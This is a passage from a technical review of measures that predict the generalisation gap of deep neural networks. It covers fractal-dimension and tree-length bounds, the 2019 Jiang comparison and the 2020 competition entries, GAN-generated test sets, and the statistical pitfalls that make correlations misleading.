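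The learning rate sets the step size, so it affects the shape of the path. To remove its influence, Tan and colleagues calculated, at each batch size, partial correlations, which compare only the parts of the dimension and the gap that the learning rate does not predict. For the five-layer MNIST network, the partial correlation between the ordinary dimension and the gap was significant at only one of six batch sizes. The loss-based dimension correlated significantly with the gap more often, but on the housing data the correlation was usually negative, reaching −0.82.

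They also tested whether the dimension and the gap were still related after controlling for the learning rate. On MNIST, 20 of 24 tests found no significant relation, while on the housing data 20 of 24 found one. The learning rate could therefore explain the result on MNIST but not all of the housing results.

Two further experiments varied something other than the learning rate and batch size. In the first, networks memorised random labels before training on the true ones, which gave them a larger gap, so both dimensions should have been higher for these networks. They were higher for AlexNet, but lower for a five-layer MNIST network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The second experiment varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and neither dimension followed the gap.

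Tan and colleagues found no pattern that users could rely on to decide when to trust the dimension. They suggest that real training may violate the theorems' assumptions, or that the term I may be so large that C hardly matters.

### Bounds for a finite number of steps

There is also a basic mismatch between the dimension theorems and real training. A training run has finitely many steps, and a finite set of points has dimension 0, because the number of boxes stops growing once they are small enough to separate the points. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem by using the length E of the minimum spanning tree directly. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

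largest gap on the path ≤ 2√[2·ln(1 + 4L√n·E)/n] + 2/√n + 3√[(I + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

L limits how fast the loss can change with the distance between two networks. It equals 1 if that distance is the share of training examples that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't.

With 50,000 examples, L = 1 and E = 10, the first term is 3.8 percentage points. If the tree were ten times as long, the term would rise only to 4.3. The last term could be far larger. An I of about 11,000 nats would make the bound vacuous, and Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for computing I. So the bound is only a reason to try E as a measure.

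Their other measure, positive magnitude, is based on magnitude, the effective number of distinct points in a set. Two points a distance d apart have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), where s sets the scale. The magnitude is 1 if the points coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. For larger sets, each point gets a weight, and positive magnitude is the sum of the positive weights.

Andreeva and colleagues took trained networks, trained them for another 5,000 steps with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and compared each measure with the largest gap on the training path. The table gives ψ for each hyperparameter and the overall τ, both calculated with the loss-based distance. GraphSage and GatedGCN are networks that process graphs, which were made from MNIST images in this experiment.

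| Network and data | Dimension: learning rate | Batch size | τ | Tree length: learning rate | Batch size | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT), CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer (Swin), CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.35 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

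Tree length is the better measure, although positive magnitude at the scale s = √n did about as well on the transformers, with τ of 0.85 and 0.62. With the ordinary distance between weight vectors, the batch-size score of tree length on ViT fell from 0.67 to −0.31, but the compression that Andreeva and colleagues used to save memory may explain part of the drop.

The objection about learning rates still applies to these scores. A ψ of 0.95 for the learning rate comes from comparing networks that differ only in learning rate, so a measure that reflected only the learning rate could score just as well. The experiment also didn't vary width or depth.

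Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace I with a term for stability, meaning how much the whole path changes when some training examples are replaced, so that the bound on the average worst gap can be estimated. They used a simpler bound that depends on the number of steps and the stability but not on the path's topology. For a vision transformer and GraphSage, it gave estimates between 48% and 105%, while the actual worst gaps were between 5 and 13 points.

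Estimating the stability also required retraining and 500 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, those examples alone would be enough to estimate the error of every network on a 500-step path to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate.

### A fractal measure from the Fourier transform

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, look at how the weights change from one pass through the data to the next. They model the logarithms of these relative changes with a stable distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution but also allows much more frequent large jumps. The squared size of its Fourier transform at frequency u is

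|φ(u)|² = exp(−2|σu|^α),

where σ is the spread. Therefore ln(−ln|φ(u)|²) plotted against ln|σu| is a straight line with slope α, and this slope is the measure. It is 2 for normally distributed changes and smaller if large jumps are more common.

The measure had a τ of 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST. Florindo and Misturini describe this as the best result on all three datasets, but in their table a PAC-Bayes measure scores slightly higher on SVHN, at 0.676. Another scores almost as high on MNIST, at 0.546. They don't state how many networks they compared, and they report no scores with individual hyperparameters held fixed, so the result could have the same weakness that Tan and colleagues found in earlier fractal measures.

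*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020), an entry in that year's competition, also uses fractal dimension, but to compare the complexity of the decision boundary with that of the data. According to its conclusion, the method is unstable and not competitive with the best entries.

### The cost compared with a test set

Evaluating a network on CIFAR-10's test set means running 10,000 images through it once. The activation measures can use fewer images, but computing the homology is slow. For VGG-16, it took Corneanu and colleagues 5 minutes and 15 seconds on one processor. In larger networks, the computation can handle only less than 1% of the units, so Ballester and colleagues sampled 3,000 units and 2,000 training images, and repeated the calculation 20 times per network with different units.

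Path measures require much more computation. The loss-based distance needs the loss of every network on the path for each training image used. Andreeva and colleagues mainly used a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. With 5,000 networks, that takes 25 million evaluations, 2,500 times as many as running one network on the test set. Path measures also require access to the training run.

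## Which measures do best when many are compared on the same networks?

Most studies of a single family of measures use their own pool of networks, so their scores are hard to compare. The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues and the 2020 competition to predict the generalisation gap both compared many measures on shared pools, but different measures did best in each.

### The 2019 comparison

Jiang and colleagues built their 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks from small convolutional blocks. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. They computed more than 40 measures. The results varied little across the repeats and were similar on SVHN. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach the required training loss of 0.01.

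Every network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each training batch, because some networks could not reliably reach a low loss without it. Before computing any measure, Jiang and colleagues merged this rescaling into the neighbouring weights, so that each measure described the function the network computes.

They also recorded how well common rules of thumb predicted the effect of each hyperparameter. The last column gives each rule's ψ, the average rank correlation among networks that differ only in that hyperparameter.

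| Hyperparameter | Values | Rule for a smaller gap | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 | Smaller batches | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0, 25%, 50% | More dropout | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | Three per optimiser (for SGD 0.01, 0.032, 0.1) | Higher | 0.733 |
| Depth | 2, 4, 8 blocks | Deeper | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | In that order | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | Three per optimiser (for SGD 0, 0.0001, 0.0005) | More | 0.735 |
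| Width | 192, 384, 768 channels | Wider | 0.171 |

The next table gives results for ten of the measures. The information score is the conditional mutual information, and the oracle is again the true gap plus noise of 2 percentage points.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | ψ, dropout | ψ, learning rate | ψ, depth | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.908 | 0.036 |
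| Training steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | −0.861 | −0.255 | 0.440 | 0.013 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | −0.718 | 0.526 | 0.013 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 | 0 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.330 | 0.004 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.240 | −0.553 | 0.001 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.593 | 0.234 | 0.758 | 0.005 |
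| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 | 0.427 | 0.141 | 0.033 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.024 |
| Worst-case sharpness, magnitude-aware | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.054 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.164 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness clearly does best, although its information score is only a third of the oracle's and close to that of an oracle with 5 points of noise (0.050).

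Sharpness also does slightly worse than the rules of thumb. Suppose each network got one point for every step in the direction that a rule recommends, and networks with more points were predicted to have smaller gaps. The Ψ of this prediction would be the average of the seven values in the first table, or 0.588. Most of the difference comes from dropout, where the rule scores 0.969 and sharpness 0.148. Sharpness does better than the rules for learning rate, weight decay, width and optimiser. Unlike the rules, it also works on a finished network whose hyperparameters are unknown.

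Of the 18 measures scored in the main text, only three have the right sign for all seven hyperparameters: magnitude-aware sharpness, the path norm and the gradient noise at the end of training. The path norm depends heavily on depth. Its τ of 0.373 is barely above the 0.362 that a measure of depth alone would get, although its Ψ shows that it contains some information beyond depth.

Gradient noise is the variance of the gradient between training batches. Jiang and colleagues were surprised by its success and believed they were the first to report it. It matters when the variance is measured, because after one pass through the training data its Ψ was only 0.098.

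The output margin did poorly, with a τ of 0.124. Tiny differences in the final training loss, which the experimenters had tried to eliminate, predicted the generalisation gap slightly better (0.149). Stopping every network at about the same loss probably left little variation in the output margins. The study did not include margins measured as distances in the input or at hidden layers, so its results do not contradict the better results for those.

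### Why some norms have the wrong sign

More dropout nearly always reduced the generalisation gap, but it increased the Frobenius norm, the distance from initialisation and the spectral bound. Under the usual theory, larger norms should come with a larger gap, because they let a network represent more complicated functions.

The number of training steps may explain this. Networks with more dropout usually needed more steps to reach a loss of 0.1, which gave their weights more time to move. The correlations for step count and distance from initialisation have the same sign for all seven hyperparameters except width, where both are weak. Distance may therefore partly reflect how long training took. Networks that took longer to fit their training data tended to generalise better in this pool, so a greater distance went with a smaller generalisation gap.

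Jiang and colleagues wondered whether weight decay explained the negative correlation between distance from the starting weights and the generalisation gap, since it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. But the correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay. Measuring distance from zero instead of from the starting weights in the spectral bound raised its τ and Ψ, but both stayed negative.

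With its sign reversed, the spectral bound would have a τ of 0.537, higher than that of sharpness. Its information score, which ignores direction, is also the highest of the norms. But much of this association with the gap comes from depth. The score is about 0.2 when any one other hyperparameter is known, but 0.08 when depth is known. Reversing the sign would also mean abandoning the theory behind the bound, in which a small value guarantees a small gap.

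The study covers seven hyperparameters, two image datasets and fairly small convolutional classifiers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not reflect the models used in production.

### A competition with hidden networks

In a comparison on one known pool, researchers can adjust a measure until it scores well. The 2020 competition guarded against this by keeping most of its 550 networks secret. As Jiang and colleagues explain in their description of the contest, it had three sets of networks:

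- Entrants could download 150 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to test their code.
- A public leaderboard showed their scores on 160 hidden networks, trained on CINIC-10 with or without batch normalisation.
- The final ranking used 240 other hidden networks, trained on Oxford Flowers, Oxford Pets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with augmentation.

Entries ran on the organisers' computers without internet access and had an average of about five minutes per network on a graphics processor. During the leaderboard phase, teams could submit up to five times a day. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reports that each team had three attempts in the final. Teams saw their final scores only after the competition had ended.

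The final tasks were also harder in some respects. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes but only 2,040 training images, or 20 per class. Some of the networks had trained on altered images, which made their response to further alterations harder to interpret.

A team's final score was 100 times its average conditional mutual information over the four final tasks. *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (Lassance, Béthune and colleagues, 2020) reports 24 contributions. The table compares the top three teams' measures on the four earlier tasks and the four final ones.

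| Measure | Earlier tasks | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First place: cluster index × error on mixed images | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Same team: margins of mixed images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Same team: margins of augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Second place: robustness to augmentation | 39.0 | 10.2 |
| Third place: similarity between classes | 12.1 | 10.0 |

The measure with the best average on the earlier tasks lost about three quarters of its score in the final, and the eventual winner had scored well below it on those earlier tasks. The third-place team had to simplify its measure for the final because of the time limit.

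These scores depend heavily on which networks are tested, so they can't be compared with those from 2019. For example, a sharpness measure that the winning team tested on the downloadable networks scored 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on SVHN. The winner's 22.9 corresponds to 0.229 on the 2019 scale, more than four times the score of magnitude-aware sharpness, but the two measures were scored on different networks.

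### How the winning measure works

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes their winning entry, which was based on two ideas. The first is that a network that generalises well should represent images of the same class consistently. For example, its activations for cats should form a compact cluster, far from the cluster for dogs.

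They measured this with the Davies–Bouldin index. Let Sᵢ be the typical distance between the activations for class i and their centre, and Mᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of classes i and j. For K classes, the index is

(1/K) · Σ maxⱼ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)/Mᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the classes i and the maximum over every other class j. If two classes have spreads of 2 and 4 and their centres are 12 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying all activations by 10 leaves it at 0.5, so the index does not have the scaling problem of unnormalised hidden margins. In practice, Natekar and Sharma averaged over the other classes instead of taking the maximum, which worked better on most tasks.

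The second idea is that the network should still recognise an image after a small change. Natekar and Sharma wanted a change that would work for any dataset without producing images unlike any the network had seen. They used the same-class mixing from perturbation response curves, with equal shares of both images, and counted how often the network misclassified the result.

Averaging images from the same class makes the test fairer, because a network that has never trained on mixtures of cats and dogs may fail on them however well it generalises. The test can also detect memorised label errors. If a dog labelled as a cat is averaged with a real cat, a network that has memorised the wrong label is likely to misclassify the mixture.

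The winning measure is the cluster index multiplied by the error rate on the mixed images. Both factors should be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps, and neither depends on the scale of the activations. As little as 1% of the training set was enough for a reasonable estimate.

However, the index's score depends strongly on the layer used to compute it. On the downloadable CIFAR-10 networks, it scored 1.8 at the first layer but 25.2 at the third-from-last. On SVHN, the scores were 8.0 and 22.2. Natekar and Sharma recommend the first layer when comparing networks of unknown architecture, because later layers may not correspond between networks. Finding the best layer requires networks whose generalisation gaps are already known.

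Their other two entries measured margins on altered training images, because two networks with equal margins on the original images may have different margins on slightly altered ones. Mixing the images before measuring margins raised the score from 40.0 to 47.3 on SVHN but lowered it from 1.9 to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. In the final, these margins did worst on Fashion-MNIST, with a score of 1.5.

### What went wrong for the other entries

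The runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal K, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), tested how a network's predictions changed when images were flipped, cropped, recoloured, partly erased or filtered to leave only edges. The network received a penalty if an alteration changed the predicted class; otherwise, the penalty was the change in that class's predicted probability.

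The penalty for a wrong answer depended on the alteration. It was 6 points after a flip and 1 point after a change in saturation, because a flip leaves texture intact and should be easier to handle. Aithal K and colleagues chose these values by experiment. Their three submissions used different penalties and scored between 33.7 and 41.8 before the final, but only about 9 to 11 in the final.

The organisers discuss such failures in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) and, according to the summary in Mouton's dissertation, found that measures based on augmentation were especially prone to overfitting the earlier tasks. An alteration can be realistic for one dataset but not for another, and some networks had already trained on altered images. The final CIFAR-10 networks, for example, had trained with random flips and crops, so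 recognising a flipped training image was weaker evidence that they would generalise.

The same summary gives a performance drop of 76% for the runners-up and 41% for the winners. The 41% figure seems to compare two different measures. The winning team's mixed-image margins averaged 38.9 on the two leaderboard tasks, and the final score of its winning measure, 22.9, is 41% lower. The winning measure itself scored lower than its rivals on the leaderboard tasks, averaging 23.9, but it hardly declined after that.

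Lassance and colleagues, who placed third, provide a clearer example of overfitting. They linked each training image to those with the most similar activations and added up the links between different classes. A network with many such links has not separated the classes well. One early version of their measure, which took the worst result from the last three layers, scored 32.6 on the downloadable networks but only 0.4 on the leaderboard.

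They then switched to a single layer and used mixed images, because a badly overfitted network can separate its original training images perfectly. This version averaged its results over up to 80 graphs of images and scored 11.2 on the downloadable networks and 13.0 on the leaderboard. The time limit in the final allowed only one graph, which reduced the score on the downloadable networks to 6.3. Scores in the final ranged from 2.3 on CIFAR-10 to 16.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

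Searching over combinations of simple measures did not win either. In *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) started with seven quantities, including the training loss, the share of confident predictions and how much the weights had changed. They tried adding, subtracting or ignoring each one, which gave 2,187 combinations. The one they submitted, which had scored best on the networks they were given, finished eighth.

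After the competition, the organisers released all the networks, so people who develop measures can now see the networks on which those measures will be judged. The best combination of perturbation response curves from Schiff and colleagues averaged 24.2 on the final tasks, slightly more than the winner, and constrained margins later averaged 27. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* criticises several later studies for not separating the development tasks from the final ones. By this standard, Natekar and Sharma's three scores are the most reliable from the competition, because each of their final submissions tested a different measure rather than another setting of the same one.

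### Testing on generated images

Zhang and colleagues got higher scores with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which they also used on the DEMOGEN pools. A GAN's generator takes random numbers and a class label and creates an image of that class. They created at least as many labelled images as the training set had, then predicted the generalisation gap by subtracting the classifier's accuracy on these images from its training accuracy.

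The table shows the information scores of a standard GAN, used with its default settings on six of the competition's eight tasks. It compares them with the highest score from any of the top three teams' final measures.

| Networks and images | Best competition score | Measure | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | Robustness to augmentation | 62.6 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 47.3 | Margins of mixed images | 34.7 |
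| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 57.8 | Robustness to augmentation | 52.8 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 34.6 | Margins of mixed images | 53.6 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 16.2 | Similarity between classes | 30.3 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10, augmented | 25.9 | Cluster index × error on mixed images | 33.5 |

The GAN beat the best competition entry on four of the six tasks, even though the best entry varied by task. It did particularly well on CIFAR-10, perhaps because researchers had designed its default settings for similar images.

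The predictions also roughly matched the actual test accuracies. Zhang and colleagues used one GAN per dataset to generate images, then measured the accuracy of classifiers from several families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, on those images. When they used this accuracy directly as the prediction, without fitting a line, R² was 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on TinyImageNet, and Kendall's τ was 0.85 and 0.80 respectively.

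This success is surprising because GANs are known to reproduce their training distribution imperfectly. They often generate only a small part of the variety in real images, and the network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones can often still do so at the end of training. Earlier research had also found that generated images were of limited use for training classifiers.

The method would also fail if the generator reproduced the training images, because every well-trained classifier would get almost all of them right and its accuracy on them couldn't be used to estimate the gap. In theory, a generator could do well in training by copying. Experiments suggest that real GANs do not, but Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains why GANs work so well here.

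They did find a clue in the classifiers' activations just before the output layer. For each class, they compared two sets of images using the Fréchet distance,

‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where μ and μ′ are the average activations and C and C′ their covariance matrices. With a single unit, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Adding the distances for all classes gives the distance between the two labelled sets.

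For the CIFAR-10 classifiers examined, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. For 162 residual networks with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images the GAN had learned from. A likely reason is that each classifier had been fitted to the training images, whereas the generated and test images were new to it. That would explain why the generated images do not behave like training images, but not why they are about as hard to classify as real test images.

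How the GAN is trained can also affect the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped only the real images during GAN training, the predictions became much less accurate for classifiers trained without such changes. Cropping and flipping the generated images in the same way solved the problem.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* accepts that accuracy on generated images is useful in practice, but objects that it does not link any characteristic of the network to its ability to generalise. The generated images act as a substitute test set, so accuracy on them can predict the generalisation gap without explaining it.

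## Why can a strong correlation mislead?

Researchers calculate the correlation between a measure and the generalisation gap on one pool of networks, and how they build that pool can create, inflate or hide the correlation. In several well-known studies, a hyperparameter, the stopping rule or the choice of networks explains at least part of a measure's high score.

### One hyperparameter behind both

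A measure can track the gap just by reflecting the learning rate, as Tan and colleagues found for fractal dimension on MNIST.

The granulated score Ψ doesn't detect this, because the one hyperparameter that varies can still affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. For the five-layer MNIST network, ordinary fractal dimension had a Ψ of 0.73, while the ratio of learning rate to batch size had a Ψ of −0.83.

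Partial correlations remove the learning rate's influence at each batch size. For the five-layer network, the partial Spearman correlation between the dimension and the gap was 0.63 at a batch size of 32 but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the five larger batch sizes. For the seven-layer network, it fell from 0.81 at a batch size of 32 to 0.19 at 256. On MNIST, then, the dimension added much predictive information beyond the learning rate only when batches were small.

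Sharpness has a similar problem. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), sharpness falls as the learning rate rises, even where the learning rate does not help predict generalisation.

A correlation that comes from a hyperparameter can still be useful. Martin and Mahoney point out that when a pooled trend and the trends within groups disagree, both may be correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A measure that mostly detects depth may be good enough for comparing downloaded networks of many depths, but choosing a learning rate at a fixed depth requires a measure that works among networks of that depth.

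### When training stops

The gap is test error minus training error, so a change in training error alone changes the gap. Suppose three networks all have a test error of 15%, but their training errors are 0%, 2% and 5% because some learned faster than others. Their gaps are 15, 13 and 10 percentage points. Training error has a correlation of exactly −1 with the gap, although the three networks do equally well on new data.

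In the 2018 margin study, Jiang and colleagues trained every network for 380 passes through the data, regardless of how well it fitted the data. In the 2019 comparison, Jiang and colleagues criticised that pool of networks because their training errors could differ widely, and instead stopped training each network at a fixed cross-entropy loss. They preferred the loss to the error count because the error count fluctuates more during training and provides no further information once it reaches zero.

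Even that precaution did not fully work. Among networks that differed only in batch size, the small remaining differences in training loss had a rank correlation of 0.440 with the gap, higher than the 0.380 for the true gap plus noise of 2 percentage points. For dropout, the correlation had the wrong sign (−0.402), so the training loss's overall score was low.

In the 2020 competition, a measure could also look informative just by picking up tiny differences in training accuracy, which was at least 99% for every network. Martin and Mahoney compared training and test accuracy among networks of similar design. R² was 0.78 in one group of VGG-like networks and 0.83 in one group trained on SVHN, and in both groups the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. In several other groups there was almost no relation, so the same measure would have looked useless there.

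Removing badly fitted networks from a pool can also change which measure looks best. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) compares disagreement and inconsistency, two measures of how much separately trained networks differ in their predictions. Disagreement correlated well with test error, and inconsistency correlated well with the gap between training and test loss. As the study excluded more networks with high training loss, disagreement's correlation with the gap rose towards that of inconsistency. This is probably because the gap nearly equals the test loss when every network fits its training data almost perfectly, so a good predictor of test performance also predicts the gap.

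### A wider range of gaps

If a predictor's typical error is e and the gaps have a standard deviation of s,

R² = 1 − e²/s².

Suppose a measure predicts networks' generalisation gaps with a root-mean-square error of 2 points. If the standard deviation of the gaps is 8 points, R² is 0.94. If it is 3 points, R² is only 0.56, although the predictions are just as accurate. Researchers can therefore raise R² by adding networks with unusually large or small gaps.

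Jiang and colleagues wanted a wide range of generalisation gaps in their 2018 pool of convolutional networks. They report training some networks with 20% of the labels corrupted, which worsens generalisation. They used heavy weight decay to get small gaps, which are hard to produce in ordinary training. The next table adds the mean squared errors, in thousandths, to the results of the full margin regression.

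| Pool | Gaps (points) | Adjusted R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1–35 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 6–13.5 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 1–75 | 0.97 | 1.6 |

The pool with the lowest R² had by far the most accurate predictions, so comparing the three results by R² alone would wrongly rank that pool's predictions as the least accurate.

Networks trained on random labels have an even larger effect on the correlation. If four ordinary networks have measures of 1, 2, 1 and 2 and gaps of 10, 10, 12 and 12 points, the correlation is zero. Adding one network trained on random labels, with a measure of 10 and a gap of 90 points, raises the correlation to 0.99, but the measure still doesn't predict which of the ordinary networks have larger gaps.

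Rank correlations are less sensitive to a single extreme network, but they can still mislead. If half of the networks in a pool were trained on random labels, a measure that only separates the two halves will order more than half of all pairs correctly.

### Two pools in one

Data augmentation can split a pool of networks into groups with different relations between the measure and the generalisation gap. About half of the networks in the 2018 pools used augmentation. Jiang and colleagues left it out of the 2019 pool so that a measure could not score well just by detecting its use.

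Pooling networks trained in different ways can also hide a correlation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* divides residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into subgroups according to whether they used augmentation and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Within each subgroup, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across the subgroups, the correlations for the sharpness measures shown were only 0.30 and −0.36. A researcher might therefore dismiss sharpness or consider it reliable, depending on whether they looked at the pooled result or a single subgroup.

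### The best of many attempts

If someone tests enough measures, at least one will correlate with the gap by chance. Suppose they test 40 measures on 20 networks, and the measures are unrelated to the gap and to one another. There is about an even chance that at least one measure will have a correlation with the gap stronger than 0.53, positive or negative. With 2,187 independent networks, the correlation that has the same chance of being exceeded is only about 0.05.

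Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain a τ of 0.484 in the large 2019 pool. But a measure may work only for the architectures and settings in a pool, and training more networks of the same kind doesn't reveal that. The competition entry that lost three quarters of its score on new tasks probably failed for this reason.

Choosing among statistics has the same effect as choosing among measures. In the 2018 study, the best four of the 20 margin statistics had an adjusted R² of 0.89 on the convolutional pool. The adjustment accounts for using four statistics in the regression, but not for selecting them from 4,845 possible sets of four. Cross-validation doesn't correct for the selection either if it happens before the split. The bias is probably small here, since all 20 statistics together did even better, but it could be serious in a pool of 20 or 30 networks.

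### A norm that predicts error without causing it

Even a correlation without these faults doesn't show that the measure affects the gap. The simple support vector machine example from Dziugaite and colleagues illustrates why.

Its training rule picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the nearest examples on both sides are a distance D from the boundary, that vector has length 1/D, which is 0.5 when D is 2 and 10 when D is 0.1.

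There may be more than one explanation of why this classifier generalises. If it has far more training examples than input dimensions, the VC dimension is enough to explain it, and the details of the training rule don't matter. But if the classifier keeps generalising equally well when the same data is represented in more and more dimensions, the VC bound can't explain this, because it grows with the number of dimensions.

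A bound based on the length of the weight vector can avoid depending on the number of dimensions. Suppose the training rule picks the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and let w* be a vector that does this for every example the source could produce. Since w* meets the rule's condition on any sample, the learned vector can't be longer than w*. This leads to an upper limit on the error that depends only on the length of w* and the size of the inputs. Nobody knows w*, so one can use the length of the learned vector instead.

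The new bound may predict the error well, but lengthening the vector after training would raise the bound and leave every answer unchanged.

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) intervened in this way on neural networks. They trained each network to give every training image a chosen output margin α, and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the layers' norms fixed. This let them set the normalised margin (the output margin divided by the weight norms and the size of the input) instead of only observing it.

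An experiment with 1,000 MNIST images first reproduced the usual result. A network trained on true labels reached 81% test accuracy, while one trained on random labels with a target margin of 10 reached 8.3% and had smaller normalised margins. With the target raised to 100 and the weights controlled, the random-label network had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was still only 10%.

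Another experiment compared two networks with the same architecture, both trained on the same 500 correctly labelled images. One also had to fit 1,000 images with random labels, with the same target margin. The two had similar margins on the 500 correctly labelled images, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. So the normalised margin alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

The normalised margin does seem to have an effect in more ordinary training. When Farhang and colleagues trained networks on only true labels, the networks trained towards larger normalised margins had higher test accuracy. They changed the margin through the size of the starting weights, through the target, and directly. The three accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the normalised margin. A measure can therefore influence the generalisation gap under one training procedure without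 predicting it under another.

### Counting the wrong predictions

To expose failures that an average can hide, Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks similar to those of the 2019 comparison, with

- five learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01;
- five depths, from 2 to 6 blocks of three convolutional layers;
- five widths, from 200 to 400 channels;
- two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN;
- four training-set sizes: 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images.

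They trained each of the 1,000 configurations with ten random seeds, giving 10,000 networks, and discarded 300 that did not fit the training data closely enough. They trained all the networks using SGD with momentum, without dropout, weight decay or augmentation, and stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01.

They tested 24 measures, including norms, output margins and several kinds of PAC-Bayesian flatness. Unlike in the 2019 comparison, the amount of training data varied between networks, so they divided each measure by the square root of the number of training examples before taking any logarithms.

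For two networks with measures C and C′ and gaps G and G′, the sign-error is

½ · E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)].

This is the share of pairs that the measure gets wrong, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

Dziugaite and colleagues calculate the sign-error separately for each environment, a set of two configurations that differ in one hyperparameter. One environment might compare depths of 2 and 3, with the learning rate, width, dataset and training-set size fixed. Ten networks with each configuration form 100 pairs, each with one network from either configuration. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

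Suppose a measure gets 5% of pairs wrong in nine environments and 100% wrong in a tenth. Its average sign-error is 14.5%, equivalent to a fairly high Kendall's τ of 0.71, but its robust sign-error is 100%.

### Removing noisy comparisons

A worst-case score would be meaningless if noise in the test set could decide the order of two gaps. This is why Dziugaite and colleagues filter out pairs whose measured gaps are too close. If two measured gaps differ by δ, and each is within δ/2 of its true value, the measured order must be correct. Their rule requires each gap to be that close with a probability above √0.5 ≈ 0.707, which for m test images means

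δ > √(3.84/m).

With 10,000 test images, the threshold is 1.96 percentage points. Pairs that differ by just over this receive almost no weight, and the weight rises with the difference. For a difference of 3 points, the order is correct with probability at least 0.96.

An environment also needs enough usable pairs. If the pairs have weights κᵢ, their effective number is (Σκᵢ)²/Σκᵢ², which equals the actual number of pairs when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single pair dominates. Environments with an effective number below 12 are excluded. Few of the 4,000 width environments (a count that apparently includes each pair of configurations in both orders) remained, because making these networks wider didn't change the gap much.

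The filter is strict. For two networks with test errors near 12%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.46 points if their mistakes are independent. A difference of 2 points is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certain which network has the lower true error. The filter therefore discards many differences that are probably real, but test-set noise is very unlikely to explain a measure's failure in the remaining environments.

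Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the analysis without the filter. The average sign-error rose for many measures, as expected if noise makes some pairs unpredictable. The worst-case values did not seem to change.

### Every measure fails somewhere

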